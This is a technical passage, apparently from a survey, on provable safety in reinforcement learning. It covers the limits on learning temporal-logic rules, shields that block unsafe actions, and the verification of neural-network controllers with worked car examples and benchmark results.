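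They proved that an LTL formula is learnable in this sense if and only if it is finitary, meaning that for some fixed number H, the first H steps of any trace decide whether the trace satisfies the formula. "p holds at the next two steps" is finitary, but the safety property "always not p" is not, because p can first occur after any number of steps.

The argument uses two nearly identical environments in which a car drives laps and chooses the left or right lane on each lap. In world A, each lap in the left lane has probability p of taking the car into a car park, where it stays safely forever, and each lap in the right lane has probability p of ending in a crash. World B swaps the lanes. In both worlds, nothing happens on the remaining laps. The rule is G ¬*crash*. A car that always takes the lane leading to the car park satisfies the rule with probability 1, while a car that always takes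 the other lane satisfies it with probability 0, because it will eventually crash.

A learner that drives N practice laps sees neither a crash nor the car park with probability (1 − p)^N. It then has no evidence about which world it is in, and in at least one of the two worlds its chance of choosing a near-optimal policy is at most one half. The probability of failure in that world is therefore at least ½(1 − p)^N. For this to be at most δ, the learner needs

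N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p).

The table gives this bound for δ = 0.05, together with the damage that the bad lane does within 100 laps.

| p | Practice laps needed | Chance of a crash within 100 laps in the bad lane |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | at least 230 | 63% |
| 0.001 | at least 2,302 | 9.5% |
| 0.000001 | at least 2.3 million | 0.01% |

Every row has the same three states and two actions, but the number of laps grows without limit as p shrinks, so no polynomial in the permitted quantities can bound it. Yang and colleagues also ran existing algorithms on an environment of this kind, with the rule "eventually reach the good state" and values of p from 0.1 down to 0.001. The algorithms needed more samples to find a near-optimal policy reliably as p got smaller.

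A crash too rare to appear in training is also rare for a single car, but not necessarily for a fleet. At p = 0.000001, a learner that drives 100,000 practice laps has a 90% chance of seeing no crash, and a single car in the bad lane would last a million laps on average. If the developer installs that policy in 1,000 cars, the fleet has about one crash for every 1,000 laps each car drives.

### Bounded horizons and discounted rules

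The last column of the table shows why a time limit restores the guarantee. If the rule covers only 100 laps and p is 0.000001, the bad lane lowers the satisfaction probability by 0.0001. Both lanes are then within a tolerance of, say, ε = 0.01, so the learner need not tell them apart. If p is large enough to matter within 100 laps, the learner can detect it with a moderate number of samples. However, the time-limited rule permits a crash on lap 101.

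Discounted LTL removes the sharp cutoff. In a discounted version of "never crash", a run that first crashes at step t scores 1 − λ^t, where the discount factor λ is below 1. With λ = 0.99, a run that first crashes at step 500 still scores 0.993 out of 1. *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* (2023) shows that small changes in the transition probabilities have only small effects on this score, which makes PAC learning possible without further assumptions. A formula that uses a single discount factor throughout can also be translated into a reward machine. But the guarantee now applies to a different rule, under which late crashes hardly count.

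Yang and colleagues list two more workarounds. A learner given the smallest non-zero transition probability in advance can calculate how many samples it needs, but nobody knows this probability for a real road. Alternatively, the learner can report the smallest ε it can justify after a fixed amount of training, but this may be 1, which gives no information about the policy.

### How well do recent methods work?

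Developers usually meet a simpler obstacle before any of these limits, which is that an untrained policy almost never receives a reward that arrives only when the whole task is complete. Bozkurt, Belta and Lin therefore treat each proposition as true to a degree that changes smoothly with the state. A simulator that can compute derivatives then shows how to change an action to increase the reward, even before the policy has completed the task. Their method earned up to twice the returns of training on the ordinary reward.

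**DeepLTL** trains one policy for many formulas. Jackermeier and Abate break each formula into sequences of conditions to reach and conditions to avoid. During training, the policy receives random sequences of this kind. It earns +1 for completing one and −1 for meeting a condition it should avoid, which also ends the run. For a new formula, a search through the LDBA finds the possible sequences, and the policy follows the one with the highest estimated value. For example, a robot that may go to either a green or a yellow region but must never enter a blue one can choose the region with the safer route.

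On 16 complex formulas, DeepLTL succeeded in 86% to 100% of runs, while the success rates of two earlier methods ranged from 7% to 100% and from 0% to 100%. The tasks took place in a grid of letters and two continuous navigation environments. None used camera images, and a given labelling function supplied the propositions. Jackermeier and Abate also discount every step, accepting a slightly lower probability of satisfying the formula in return for faster completion, which is a questionable trade for a safety rule.

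**Automaton Constrained Q-Learning (ACQL)** (Manganaris, Giammarino and Qureshi, 2025) handles safety and progress separately. Each automaton state specifies the next goals and the condition that must hold to avoid a dead end. One network estimates future reward, and another estimates the smallest safety margin over the rest of the run, measured by STL robustness. The policy takes the action with the highest estimated reward among those with a positive estimated margin. Because rewards are rare, training also relabels failed attempts as if a place the robot reached had been the goal.

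The experiments used a simulated point mass, a quadcopter and a four-legged robot. On the tasks with a region to avoid, ACQL's average success rate ranged from 60% to 100%, whereas the two comparison methods never exceeded 15%. The 60% average had a standard deviation of 54.8 points over five training runs, which fits three policies that always succeeded and two that never did.

Replacing the smallest margin with a sum of costs, as in the constrained MDPs described earlier, lowered success on the safety tasks from 75.4% to 4.6%. ACQL's convergence proof covers only finitely many states, so it does not apply to these robots. ACQL's propositions are functions of the true state, and none of the policies used images. The researchers also ran a policy on a real robot arm in a cabinet whose geometry matched the simulation exactly. They leave partial observability to future work.

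**TL-VLA** is a vision-language-action model, a large neural network that turns camera images and a task description into robot movements. In *Beyond Natural-Language Instructions*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) replace the usual written instruction with a graph of a temporal-logic formula. The model learns by imitating demonstrations, so the formula is an input and not a source of reward. During a run, the policy receives no labels and has to infer its progress from the current images. The benchmark software builds the formulas from its own task definitions and uses the simulator to judge success.

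TL-VLA completed all five tasks in 62.3% of sequences of five consecutive manipulation tasks, compared with 48.6% for a similar model with written instructions. Much of the gain came from extra training on robot data, since a model with written instructions and similar data reached 53.5%. Without the extra training, the model with formulas reached only 30.8%. The advantage of formulas was clearer when order mattered. On a task that required moving three bowls in a fixed sequence, success rose from 0% to 55%, though over only 20 trials.

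A harder test used 128 formulas absent from training, all of which included obstacles to avoid. The model's first attempt satisfied the formula in 18.75% of cases. Liu and colleagues emphasise the 59.6% of cases in which at least one of 256 attempts satisfied the formula, but a robot that hits an obstacle cannot undo the collision by trying again. All these results come from simulation and a single training run per model.

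### What a success rate can support

The ACQL policy for the robot arm succeeded in all 16 of its simulated test runs. A policy with a true failure rate of 17% would still have about a 5% chance of passing all 16. To support a claim of fewer than one violation in 1,000 runs with 95% confidence, an evaluator would need about 3,000 runs without a violation.

Those runs would also have to resemble the runs in actual use, where the labels would have to be correct too. DeepLTL and ACQL also need labels after training, because the policy's input depends on the automaton's state. A policy that never broke the rule in the simulator can therefore drive through the zone at full speed after a missed start sign. A success rate is evidence of how a policy behaves under the tested conditions, but it does not prove that the policy satisfies the formula, because "always" covers every run the policy can produce.

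## How does a shield block unsafe actions?

A shield checks each action before it reaches the environment, so safety no longer depends on what the policy has learned. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues brought shielding to reinforcement learning in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017). They compute the shield before training from two finite-state machines, a safety automaton for the rule and a coarse model of the environment called the abstraction. At each step, the abstraction reads the action and a label that summarises the state, such as "gap of three cells". It enters a failure state if the environment does something the model excludes.

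Together, the two machines define a game. In each round, the environment chooses a label and the system responds with an action. The system loses if the safety automaton reaches its bad state while the environment is still behaving as the abstraction allows. The winning region is the set of game states from which the system can ensure that it never loses, whatever the environment does.

The standard algorithm for finding this region, which Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025) also use in *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications*, works by elimination. It starts with W₀, the set of all states that do not yet violate the rule. It then repeatedly discards every state that has no reliable way of staying in the set:

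W_{i+1} = {x in W_i : for some action a, every state in f(x, a) is in W_i}.

f(x, a) is the set of states that could follow x under action a. With finitely many states, the algorithm eventually stops discarding states, and those that remain form the winning region. In a winning state x, the shield allows exactly the actions a for which every state in f(x, a) is also winning.

### A car on a grid

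The car example from the earlier sections can be solved by hand if the gap g is a whole number of cells and the speed v is 0, 1 or 2. Each action changes v by at most 1, and then the gap shrinks by the new v. A gap of 0 or less is a crash.

At (g, v) = (1, 2), braking reduces the speed to 1, and the gap then shrinks to 0. Holding the speed also ends in a crash. The car has not yet hit anything, but it has already lost, so the algorithm discards this state in its first round. Only two moves lead into (1, 2), namely holding speed at (3, 2) and accelerating at (3, 1). Both of those states have another action that keeps the car safe, so the second round discards nothing and the algorithm stops. The shield allows the following actions:

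| Gap | Speed 0 | Speed 1 | Speed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | hold | brake | none (already lost) |
| 2 | hold, accelerate | brake, hold | brake |
| 3 | hold, accelerate | brake, hold | brake |
| 4 or more | hold, accelerate | brake, hold, accelerate | brake, hold |

A rule that checked only one step ahead for a crash would permit holding speed at (3, 2), since the next gap is 1. The shield forbids it because no action after that could prevent a crash.

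So far, each action has had only one possible outcome. Suppose the road is slippery, and whenever the car moves it may slide one cell further than intended. Braking from (2, 2) may now take the car into the obstacle, so (2, 2) is unsafe as well. Holding speed 2 becomes unsafe at gaps of 4 and 5, because the car could end up in (2, 2). The car must therefore brake at a gap of 5, even though it would not slide on most runs.

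When a rule depends on past events, the game state also includes the state of the safety automaton. One of Alshiekh and colleagues' examples is a water tank that must never overflow or run dry. Its inflow valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds. Up to 2 litres per second flow in while the valve is open, and the outflow may be zero. The tank holds 100 litres, but the shield forbids opening the valve when the tank contains more than 93, because the valve would then have to stay open for three seconds.

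### What the shield guarantees

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shield is correct and that it interferes as little as possible. Correctness means that no run violates the rule and that the policy always has at least one action left. It follows because the run starts in the winning region, every allowed action keeps it there, and every winning state has an allowed action. The proof holds for any policy, even one that chooses at random.

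The shield's guarantee assumes that the environment never does anything the abstraction excludes. If it does, the game counts as won for the system, and the guarantee lapses from that moment. A shield computed for a dry road allows the car to hold its speed at (4, 2). On a slippery road the car may then slide to (1, 2), where the shield has no safe action available.

A shield interferes minimally if it blocks an action only when, in some environment consistent with the abstraction and the run so far, the action would create a risk of violation that no later behaviour could remove. Because this also depends on the abstraction, the shield for the slippery road interferes minimally under its own model but makes the car brake two cells earlier than necessary on a dry road.

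A shield can act before or after the policy chooses. A preemptive shield gives the policy a list of safe actions to choose from. A post-posed shield receives the chosen action and replaces it only if it is unsafe. This also works for a trained policy that can't be retrained. If the policy submits a ranking of actions instead of a single one, the shield executes the highest-ranked safe action.

### The first experiments

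Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields on grid worlds, a simulated car, the water tank and the Atari game *Seaquest*. Computing the shields took two seconds or less where they report the time. The simulated car had to drive around a block, and its shield's only input was which sides of the car were within 60 pixels of a wall. The shielded car never crashed and learned faster than the unshielded car, which was still crashing at the end of training. In one grid world, the shielded policy reached the highest reward, but a large penalty for unsafe actions kept the unshielded policy from reaching it.

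In *Seaquest*, the policy controls a submarine and receives only images of the screen. The shield enforced two rules. The submarine must surface before its oxygen runs out, and it must not surface without rescued divers while it still has enough oxygen. The policy broke neither rule and scored as well as before. However, the shield read the depth, the oxygen level and the number of divers directly from the simulator's memory, not from the images. The experiment therefore shows that a shield can protect an image-based policy if something else supplies the true state.

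The policy may also come to rely on the shield. If a shield silently replaces unsafe actions, the policy never experiences their consequences and has no reason to avoid them. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues tested this on a two-player version of *Snake* in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022). In most of their experiments, policies trained with a shield behaved less safely once it was removed than policies trained without one. This happened even when the shield gave a negative reward for each blocked action. The shield therefore has to stay in place after training.

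### When some risk is unavoidable

If every movement on an icy road carries a small risk, a shield that allows only risk-free actions may keep the car from moving. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018) therefore describes a shield that compares each action's risk with the lowest risk achievable from the same state, and blocks the action only if its risk is too large a multiple of that minimum.

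*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák et al., 2026) shows that this does not limit the risk of a whole run. In one example, a run has three stages, and the last carries an unavoidable 10% risk. In each of the first two stages, the policy can choose an action that adds another 10% risk. Taking one of these actions and otherwise behaving safely gives a total risk of 19%, so a shield that allows up to twice the 10% minimum permits it. The same calculation permits the risky action at the second stage. A policy that takes both fails with probability 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1%, which exceeds a 20% limit for the whole run.

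The comparison can also be too strict. If some action is perfectly safe, the minimum risk is zero, and so is any multiple of it. The probabilistic shield then blocks every action that carries any risk, just as the classical shield does.

Heck and colleagues also prove that for any risk limit strictly between 0 and 1, there are environments in which every shield either permits too much risk or interferes with a policy that meets the limit. Suppose the limit is 50% and a car is equally likely to go down either of two roads. On each road, the policy can choose a safe action or one that certainly causes a crash. A policy that takes the crashing action on only one road has a total risk of 50%, which is acceptable, but a policy that takes it on both always crashes. When the car is on one road, the shield cannot tell from the run what the policy would have done on the other. To keep the risk within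 the limit, it has to block the crashing action on at least one road, which interferes with a policy that takes that action only there and so meets the limit.

One remedy is to build the shield from recorded behaviour. At first, the shield allows only the safest actions. The program then adds recorded choices one at a time, keeping each only if the worst policy that the enlarged shield would allow still meets the limit. The order matters because choices added early use up the permitted risk. The program can also add choices from new runs while the system is in use, but only between runs, because updating the shield in the middle of a run breaks the guarantee.

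On a drone delivery task with a 20% limit and a policy that ignored safety, the shields compared as follows:

| Shield | Actions allowed | Probability of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Classical | 21% | 0% |
| Risk compared with the minimum by difference | 100% | 24% |
| Built from recorded behaviour | 66% | 20% |

The third shield meets the limit and leaves the policy far more freedom than the classical one, but its guarantee requires a complete model of the environment, including the exact transition probabilities.

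### Shields computed during the run

Computing a shield in advance means analysing every state, and the number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues instead analyse only the states that could occur soon, and do so while the policy is still carrying out its last decision. For each action available at the next decision, their shield computes the probability of a violation within k steps. It blocks actions that are too risky compared with the safest alternative, so at least one action always remains available.

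A shield can allow a fatal mistake if k, the number of steps it looks ahead, is too small. On the car's grid, a shield with k = 1 permits holding speed at (3, 2), which leads to (1, 2), where every action is fatal. A shield with k = 2 blocks that mistake. In larger environments, the necessary k may be unknown, and a larger k takes more computation. The method also has no upper limit on computing time, so it suits only systems that can safely wait for an answer.

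The rule may also change, for example when a robot discovers new obstacles. Corsi and colleagues divide the robot's surroundings into cells and compute one shield for each cell that might contain an obstacle. Their coarsest grid has 400 cells, so preparing a separate shield for every combination of obstacles would require 2^400 computations. Instead, the program combines the shields for the obstacles that are present and allows only actions that all of them allow. It must then search for dead ends again, because an action that is safe with respect to each of two obstacles can still lead to a place where avoiding one means hitting the other.

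The robot's sensors have a limited range, so Corsi and colleagues treat everything beyond it as an obstacle. If the new view contains no safe plan, the robot continues with the previous shield, which still works because it never relied on unseen space. The proof assumes obstacles do not move. Updating the shield dynamically was up to five times faster than recomputing it from scratch. However, an update still took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds on average, while one step of the simulated robot lasts 0.1 seconds. In some simulations, the robot stayed safe but got stuck.

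### Continuous speeds and distances

Dividing a continuous state into cells makes a shield more cautious than necessary, because it must treat all states in a cell alike. *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Corsi and colleagues, 2024) avoids cells by writing collision-avoidance rules directly as inequalities over real numbers. The robot measures distances with lidar, which sends out laser beams in fixed directions. One rule requires any forward move to be shorter than the free distance along the beams in the robot's path. When the policy proposes a forbidden action, an optimiser can pick the closest permitted one.

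Such a shield fails if its rules contradict each other and leave the robot no permitted action. Kim and colleagues therefore check before deployment that every possible combination of sensor readings and shield memory leaves at least one permitted action. This check can find contradictions that testing misses. For example, Kim and colleagues added a rule against repeating the same action in the same place, to stop the robot from going back and forth. One version of this rule, with a memory of 100 steps, caused no problems in 500 test runs, but the formal check found that the robot could run out of permitted actions.

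Four trained policies collided in 1% to 4% of runs without a shield. A fifth policy, which received no lidar data, collided in 78%. The collision shield reduced all five rates to zero. With the rule against repetition and the optimiser, the fifth policy reached its target in 69% of runs, up from 22%, but about 1% of its runs again ended in a collision. Kim and colleagues attribute these collisions to obstacles that the lidar beams missed. Because the shield's rules applied to the lidar readings, the robot could satisfy them and still hit an undetected obstacle.

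Rules with deadlines, such as "visit the charger within 60 seconds", need a different calculation. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning Under Dynamic Temporal Logic Constraints* (Yüksel, Buyukkocak and Aksaray, 2026) enforces such rules, written in signal temporal logic, even if the charger moves. The method tracks the time left minus the longest time the trip could take. Suppose the charger is 30 m away and moves at up to 0.5 m/s. The robot may have to cover 30 + 0.5 × 60 = 60 m. If its top speed is 2 m/s and disturbances can slow it by 0.5 m/s, it needs up to 40 seconds, which leaves 20 seconds to spare. The robot can explore freely while this margin is positive, and the method corrects its actions to keep the margin from becoming negative. The calculation assumes that the robot can immediately move in any direction, which a car cannot do.

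### Who supplies the model?

The main objection to shields is that someone must first have a correct model of the danger. Alshiekh and colleagues call this the main downside of their approach but consider it unavoidable, because no one can tell which actions are unsafe without such a model.

The model can leave out everything irrelevant to safety, which weakens the objection. The water-tank shield needs the limits on inflow and outflow, but not the heater's energy consumption, which the policy has to learn. Exact probabilities are often unnecessary too. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes software that can replace each random event with a choice by an adversary, as in the sliding car example above. The shield then blocks more actions, but its guarantee holds whatever the probabilities are, provided that the model includes every event that can happen.

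Data can replace part of the designer's knowledge. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) starts from a small set of states already accepted as safe. It uses one batch of data to propose a larger set and a separate batch to test it, and the shield adopts the larger set only if the test succeeds. The method still needs the initial safe set, applies only to a restricted class of environments, and gives a probabilistic guarantee.

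None of these replies provides the current state. On the grid, the shield has to look up the right row and column of its table at every step.

### Acting on a set of possible states

If the state is uncertain, a shield can keep a list of all the states the system might be in. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) does this for POMDPs. After each action, the shield updates the list to the states that action could have led to, then removes those that could not have produced the new observation.

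Suppose the car's speed is known, but its sensor reports only "near" for gaps up to 3 and "far" for larger ones. The car is at (5, 2) or (6, 2), and it can hold its speed in both states. If it does, one step later it is at (3, 2) or (4, 2). If the sensor then reports "near", only (3, 2) remains possible and the car must brake. If the sensor fails to respond, both states remain possible, and the car must still brake because (3, 2) requires it.

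The list records which states are possible but not how likely they are. These probabilities do not matter for rules that must hold with certainty, since even a 1% chance of being at (3, 2) rules out holding speed. *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs* (2020) likewise notes that the winning region does not depend on the transition probabilities, as long as the model has the right set of possible transitions.

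In the car's case, braking is allowed in every winning state with positive speed, so the states on the list always have an action in common. In other systems, they may not. For example, when the lane of an obstacle is unknown, a car may need to steer left in one case and right in the other. The shield has to prevent this, so its designer must solve the game over sets of states, and n states can form up to 2^n − 1 non-empty sets. The 2020 paper computes a large winning region instead of the largest one. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) divides the task among smaller shields, each of which limits how many states its list can contain.

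All these methods assume a model that specifies which observations each state can produce. For the "near" and "far" sensor, this model takes one line. For a camera, it would have to cover every image that a gap of three cells can produce, with any obstacle and in any weather or light, which nobody can write down. Researchers have therefore tried giving shields uncertain detections, or building shields on learned world models, which predict future observations from past ones.

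In either case, the shield needs an estimate that includes the true state for every image the camera produces. If a vision system reports a gap of 4 when the car is at (3, 2), the shield permits holding speed, and the car arrives at (1, 2), where even a correct reading comes too late to prevent a crash. If the system had reported "3 or 4", the shield would have forced the car to brake. But a system that always reports "1 or more" would keep a stationary car from ever moving, so the estimate also has to be narrow enough to let the car drive.

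## How is a policy proved safe when it observes a few numbers?

A car would not need a shield if its developer could prove, before deployment, that its policy never causes a collision. Such proofs are most advanced for policies that take a short list of numbers as input, so suppose for now that the car measures its gap and speed exactly. The proof is still difficult because the policy is a neural network with thousands of learned weights, and we cannot tell how it will behave by inspecting them.

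The basic tool is a neural-network verifier, which takes a network f, a set of inputs X and a set of allowed outputs Y, and checks whether f(x) is in Y for every x in X. *Neural Network Verification in Control* (Everett, 2021) expresses this as minimising a margin over X, where the margin is positive for allowed outputs. If the minimum is positive, the property holds for all of the infinitely many inputs in X. A verifier returns a proof, a counterexample or "unknown".

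### Bounding what a network can output

Many of these networks consist of ReLU neurons, which output max(0, z) for an input z. A network with two such neurons can control the car's brakes:

b = ReLU(v) − ReLU(v − 5).

Here v is the speed and b is the amount by which the car slows down in the next second. The formula gives b = v up to 5 m/s and b = 5 above that, so the car always brakes as hard as it can until it stops. Suppose we want to prove that b ≥ 0 for all speeds from 0 to 10 m/s, meaning that the network never speeds the car up. The true range of b over these speeds is [0, 5].

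**Interval bound propagation** passes intervals through the network. The first neuron's output is in [0, 10] and the second's is in [0, 5], so b is in [−5, 10]. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the property. The value −5 would require the first neuron to output 0 while the second outputs 5, and no single speed produces both outputs.

**Linear bound propagation**, as in the method CROWN, tracks how each neuron depends on the input. For speeds from 0 to 10, the first neuron outputs exactly v and the second outputs at most v/2, so b ≥ v − v/2 = v/2 ≥ 0, which proves the property. An upper bound on b needs a line that lies below the second neuron's output. The line 0 gives b ≤ 10, while v − 5 gives the exact bound b ≤ 5. A later version, α-CROWN, searches for the best such lines.

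If the bounds are inconclusive, **branch and bound** divides the problem into smaller cases, and divides those again if necessary. It can split the range of inputs or split on whether a neuron is on or off. Here, splitting at v = 5 does both. Below 5, the second neuron outputs 0 and b = v. Above 5, it outputs v − 5 and b = 5. Linear bounds are exact in both cases.

**Exact encodings** describe the network as a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables can only be 0 or 1. If a neuron's input z lies between L < 0 and U > 0, four inequalities describe its output y:

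y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ U·d, y ≤ z − L(1 − d).

Setting d = 1 forces y = z, and d = 0 forces y = 0. A solver can then find the exact minimum by searching over the values of d. With 300 neurons there are up to 2^300 combinations, although bounds often show that a neuron is always on or always off for the inputs being checked.

### How hard is the exact problem?

Everett notes that the exact problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. Encoding a logic puzzle as a network helps show why. The 3-SAT problem is to choose true or false for each variable so that every clause, such as "p or q or not r", is true. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the neuron ReLU(r − p − q) outputs 1 if this clause is false and 0 if it is true. Two more neurons per variable compute ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1), which is zero at x = 0 and x = 1 but positive in between, so requiring it to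 be zero rules out the values in between. A verifier that could always determine quickly whether all these outputs can be zero at once would also solve 3-SAT quickly.

Many practical cases are easier. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. A simple tool that used linear bounds but no branch and bound found only 544 proofs, though it also ran without a graphics processor.

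Verifiers can have bugs. The organisers recorded 94 incorrect or unsupported results for the tool in fourth place and one for the winner. They recorded none for the runner-up, which its developers wrote in two months with an AI coding tool. But the correct answer is usually unknown, so the organisers can detect a false proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. In the long term, they want to require proofs that a separate program can check.

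### From one decision to a whole run

A verifier's answer covers a single decision. To prove that the car never collides, one has to follow the policy and the car together over many steps, which is called closed-loop verification. Reachability analysis does this with sets of states. It starts from the set R₀ of possible initial states and repeats three operations:

1. Bound the actions that the network can choose in R_t.
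2. Use the equations of motion to compute a set R_{t+1} that contains every possible next state.
3. Check whether R_{t+1} contains an unsafe state.

If none of the sets up to R_T contains a collision, no run from R₀ collides within T steps. However, each set is an over-approximation that may include states the car can never reach, so a collision in a computed set may be a false alarm.

Suppose the car uses the braking network above and starts with a gap of 20 to 30 m and a speed of 8 to 10 m/s. Assume step 1 computes the exact range of b each time, but step 2 treats v and b as independent.

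| Step | Computed gap (m) | Computed speed (m/s) | True gap (m) | True speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 to 30 | 8 to 10 | 20 to 30 | 8 to 10 |
| 1 | 10 to 22 | 3 to 5 | 10 to 22 | 3 to 5 |
| 2 | 5 to 19 | 0 to 2 | 5 to 19 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 to 19 | 0 to 2 | 5 to 19 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 to 19 | 0 to 2 | 5 to 19 | 0 |
| 5 | −1 to 19 | 0 to 2 | 5 to 19 | 0 |

The real car stops after two seconds with at least 5 m to spare, but the analysis reports a possible collision at step 5. The error begins at step 2, where the calculation combines the highest speed, 5 m/s, with the weakest braking, a 3 m/s reduction in speed. The network would brake that weakly only if the car were moving at 3 m/s.

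### How the error grows

An even simpler system shows how fast this error can grow. Let x′ = x − u with u = 0.5x, and let x start in [0, 1]. Each step halves x, so the true set of states is [0, 0.5] after one step and [0, 0.25] after two.

If the analysis treats x and u as independent, the first step subtracts [0, 0.5] from [0, 1] and gives [−0.5, 1]. In the second step, u is in [−0.25, 0.5], which gives [−1, 1.25]. The computed interval's width grows by a factor of 1.5 at each step, while the true width halves. After ten steps, the computed width is about 58 and the true width is about 0.001.

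**Splitting the initial set** reduces the error. Starting separately from [0, 0.5] and [0.5, 1] gives [−0.25, 0.5] and [0, 0.75] after one step. Their union, [−0.25, 0.75], is closer to the true set than the [−0.5, 1] obtained without splitting. After two steps, the union is [−0.5, 0.75] instead of [−1, 1.25]. But each piece still grows by a factor of 1.5 per step. Keeping every piece narrower than 0.1 after ten steps would require starting with 577 pieces. The same resolution in two dimensions would require about 333,000 pieces.

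**Analysing several steps at once** removes the cause of the error. If the analysis keeps the formula u = 0.5x instead of replacing u with an interval, then x′ = 0.5x and x″ = 0.25x, so the range after two steps is exactly [0, 0.25]. A real network is not linear, but linear bounds on its output can serve the same purpose. Suppose a verifier shows that u is always within 0.05 of 0.5x. Then x″ is within 0.075 of 0.25x, so it lies in [−0.075, 0.325]. In this example, the error never exceeds 0.1 for any number of steps.

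*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) compares tools including CROWN-Reach, which works in a similar way. It represents the system's motion by polynomials with an error term and combines them symbolically with linear bounds on the network. Keeping these dependencies takes more computation, and the error terms can still grow if the system is strongly nonlinear.

A controller that acts more often usually controls better but is harder to verify. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak, 2024) explains that a higher control frequency means more steps in the same period, and each step adds error. Earlier methods could therefore guarantee safety only in a smaller part of the state space when the controller ran faster. The paper's method replaces the network in each small region with a linear function plus an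 error bound, so standard reachability tools can treat the control as continuous.

### A verdict for each cell

Reachability analysis usually covers a limited time. To cover unlimited time, one can divide the state space into finitely many cells. One cell might contain every state with a gap of 4 to 5 m and a speed of 0 to 1 m/s. A verifier bounds the actions that the policy can take in each cell, and the equations of motion are then used to find which cells could come next. This gives a graph with an arrow from each cell to its possible successors.

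A backward search then starts from the cells that contain a collision and marks every cell from which the arrows lead to one of them. A policy that starts in any unmarked cell stays safe forever. Computing a shield is similar, but a shield needs only one safe action in each state, whereas here every action the policy might take must be safe.

A marked cell may still be safe. With the braking network, every car in the cell just described stops within a second. But speeds of 0 and 0.9 m/s fall in the same range, so the graph doesn't record that the car has stopped. The graph therefore includes a path in which the car creeps forward again, one cell at a time, until it hits the obstacle. A separate cell for stationary cars would remove this false alarm.

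In *Trainify*, Jin, Tian and colleagues train a network that receives the boundaries of the current cell of the state space instead of the exact state, so it chooses the same action everywhere in the cell. A model checker can then test temporal formulas on the resulting finite system, including some that require more than avoiding a bad state. If a formula fails, the program divides the cells in the counterexample into smaller ones and continues training. Jin and colleagues tested the method on six standard control tasks and report rewards comparable to or better than those of ordinary training. The method requires known, deterministic equations of motion.

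Dividing each variable's range into ten parts gives 100 cells for the car's two variables but a trillion for the 12 variables that describe a small drone's motion. Using cells is therefore practical only for systems with few variables, unless the program can use large cells for most of the space.

### Proof by certificate

A certificate avoids computing the reachable states altogether. The most common kind for safety is a barrier function B, which assigns a number to each state and satisfies three conditions:

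- B is negative in every initial state.
- B is zero or positive in every unsafe state.
- If B is negative in a state, it is also negative in the next state under the policy.

Together these imply that B stays negative forever, so the system never reaches an unsafe state. For the car with the braking network and speeds up to 10 m/s, a suitable function is

B(g, v) = v + ReLU(v − 5) − g,

which is the stopping distance minus the gap g. At 10 m/s the stopping distance is 15 m, so B is at most 15 − 20 = −5 in the initial states used above. A collision means g ≤ 0, which makes B zero or positive. In each step, the gap and the remaining stopping distance both shrink by v, so B does not change. This proves that the car never collides, for any number of steps, where the interval calculation raised a false alarm at step 5.

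B is a small ReLU network. If the equations of motion can also be written as a network, an ordinary verifier can check all three conditions. One benchmark described by Ladner and colleagues does this for control tasks with two to six state variables and networks with 1,000 to 4,000 parameters. Another benchmark uses a drone moving in a vertical plane. Its certificates are Lyapunov functions, which decrease over time and so show that the system settles near a target. A trained network approximates the drone's equations of motion, so a proof applies to that approximation.

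Finding the certificate is the difficult part. Developers can train a network on sampled states, use a verifier to find a state where a condition fails, and train again with that state. If they find no certificate, the policy may still be safe.

#### Random environments and richer rules

If the environment is random, a supermartingale can replace a barrier function. The supermartingale is a function V that is never negative, is at least 1 in every unsafe state, and does not increase on average from one step to the next. The probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is then at most the value of V at the start.

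Suppose a car is following another, and in each step the gap grows by 1 m with probability 2/3 and shrinks by 1 m with probability 1/3. Let V = (1/2)^g. The average value of V after one step is

2/3 · (1/2)^(g+1) + 1/3 · (1/2)^(g−1) = (1/2)^g,

so V stays the same on average, and it equals 1 at a gap of zero. A car that starts with a gap of 10 m therefore has a probability of at most 1/1,024 of ever colliding. Such a bound is possible because the gap tends to grow. If every step carried at least some fixed risk, a collision would be certain in the long run and no useful supermartingale would exist.

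Certificates can also cover temporal formulas if they depend on the state of the formula's automaton. For the low-speed zone, one function applies while the car is outside the zone and another while it is inside. The first function must already be zero or positive for a car that is one second from the sign at 15 m/s, because even with full braking the car would pass the sign at 10 m/s.

A rule such as "visit the charger again and again" requires more than avoiding bad states. A suitable certificate is a function that is never negative and decreases by at least a fixed amount at every step, except when the robot is at the charger, where the function may increase. The function cannot decrease forever without becoming negative, so the robot must keep returning to the charger. In random environments, the decrease only has to hold on average.

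### What can current tools prove?

In 2026, Sasaki and colleagues compared four closed-loop tools on 12 benchmarks. The controllers had at most 1,000 neurons, five hidden layers and 12 inputs. The table shows a selection, where "5 × 20" means five layers of 20 neurons.

| Benchmark | State variables | Network | Horizon | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car following another car | 6 | 5 × 20 | 5 s, 50 steps | all four tools found a proof, in 0.1 to 3.2 s |
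| Unicycle reaching a target | 4 | 1 × 500 | 10 s, 50 steps | three tools found a proof, in 7 to 11 s |
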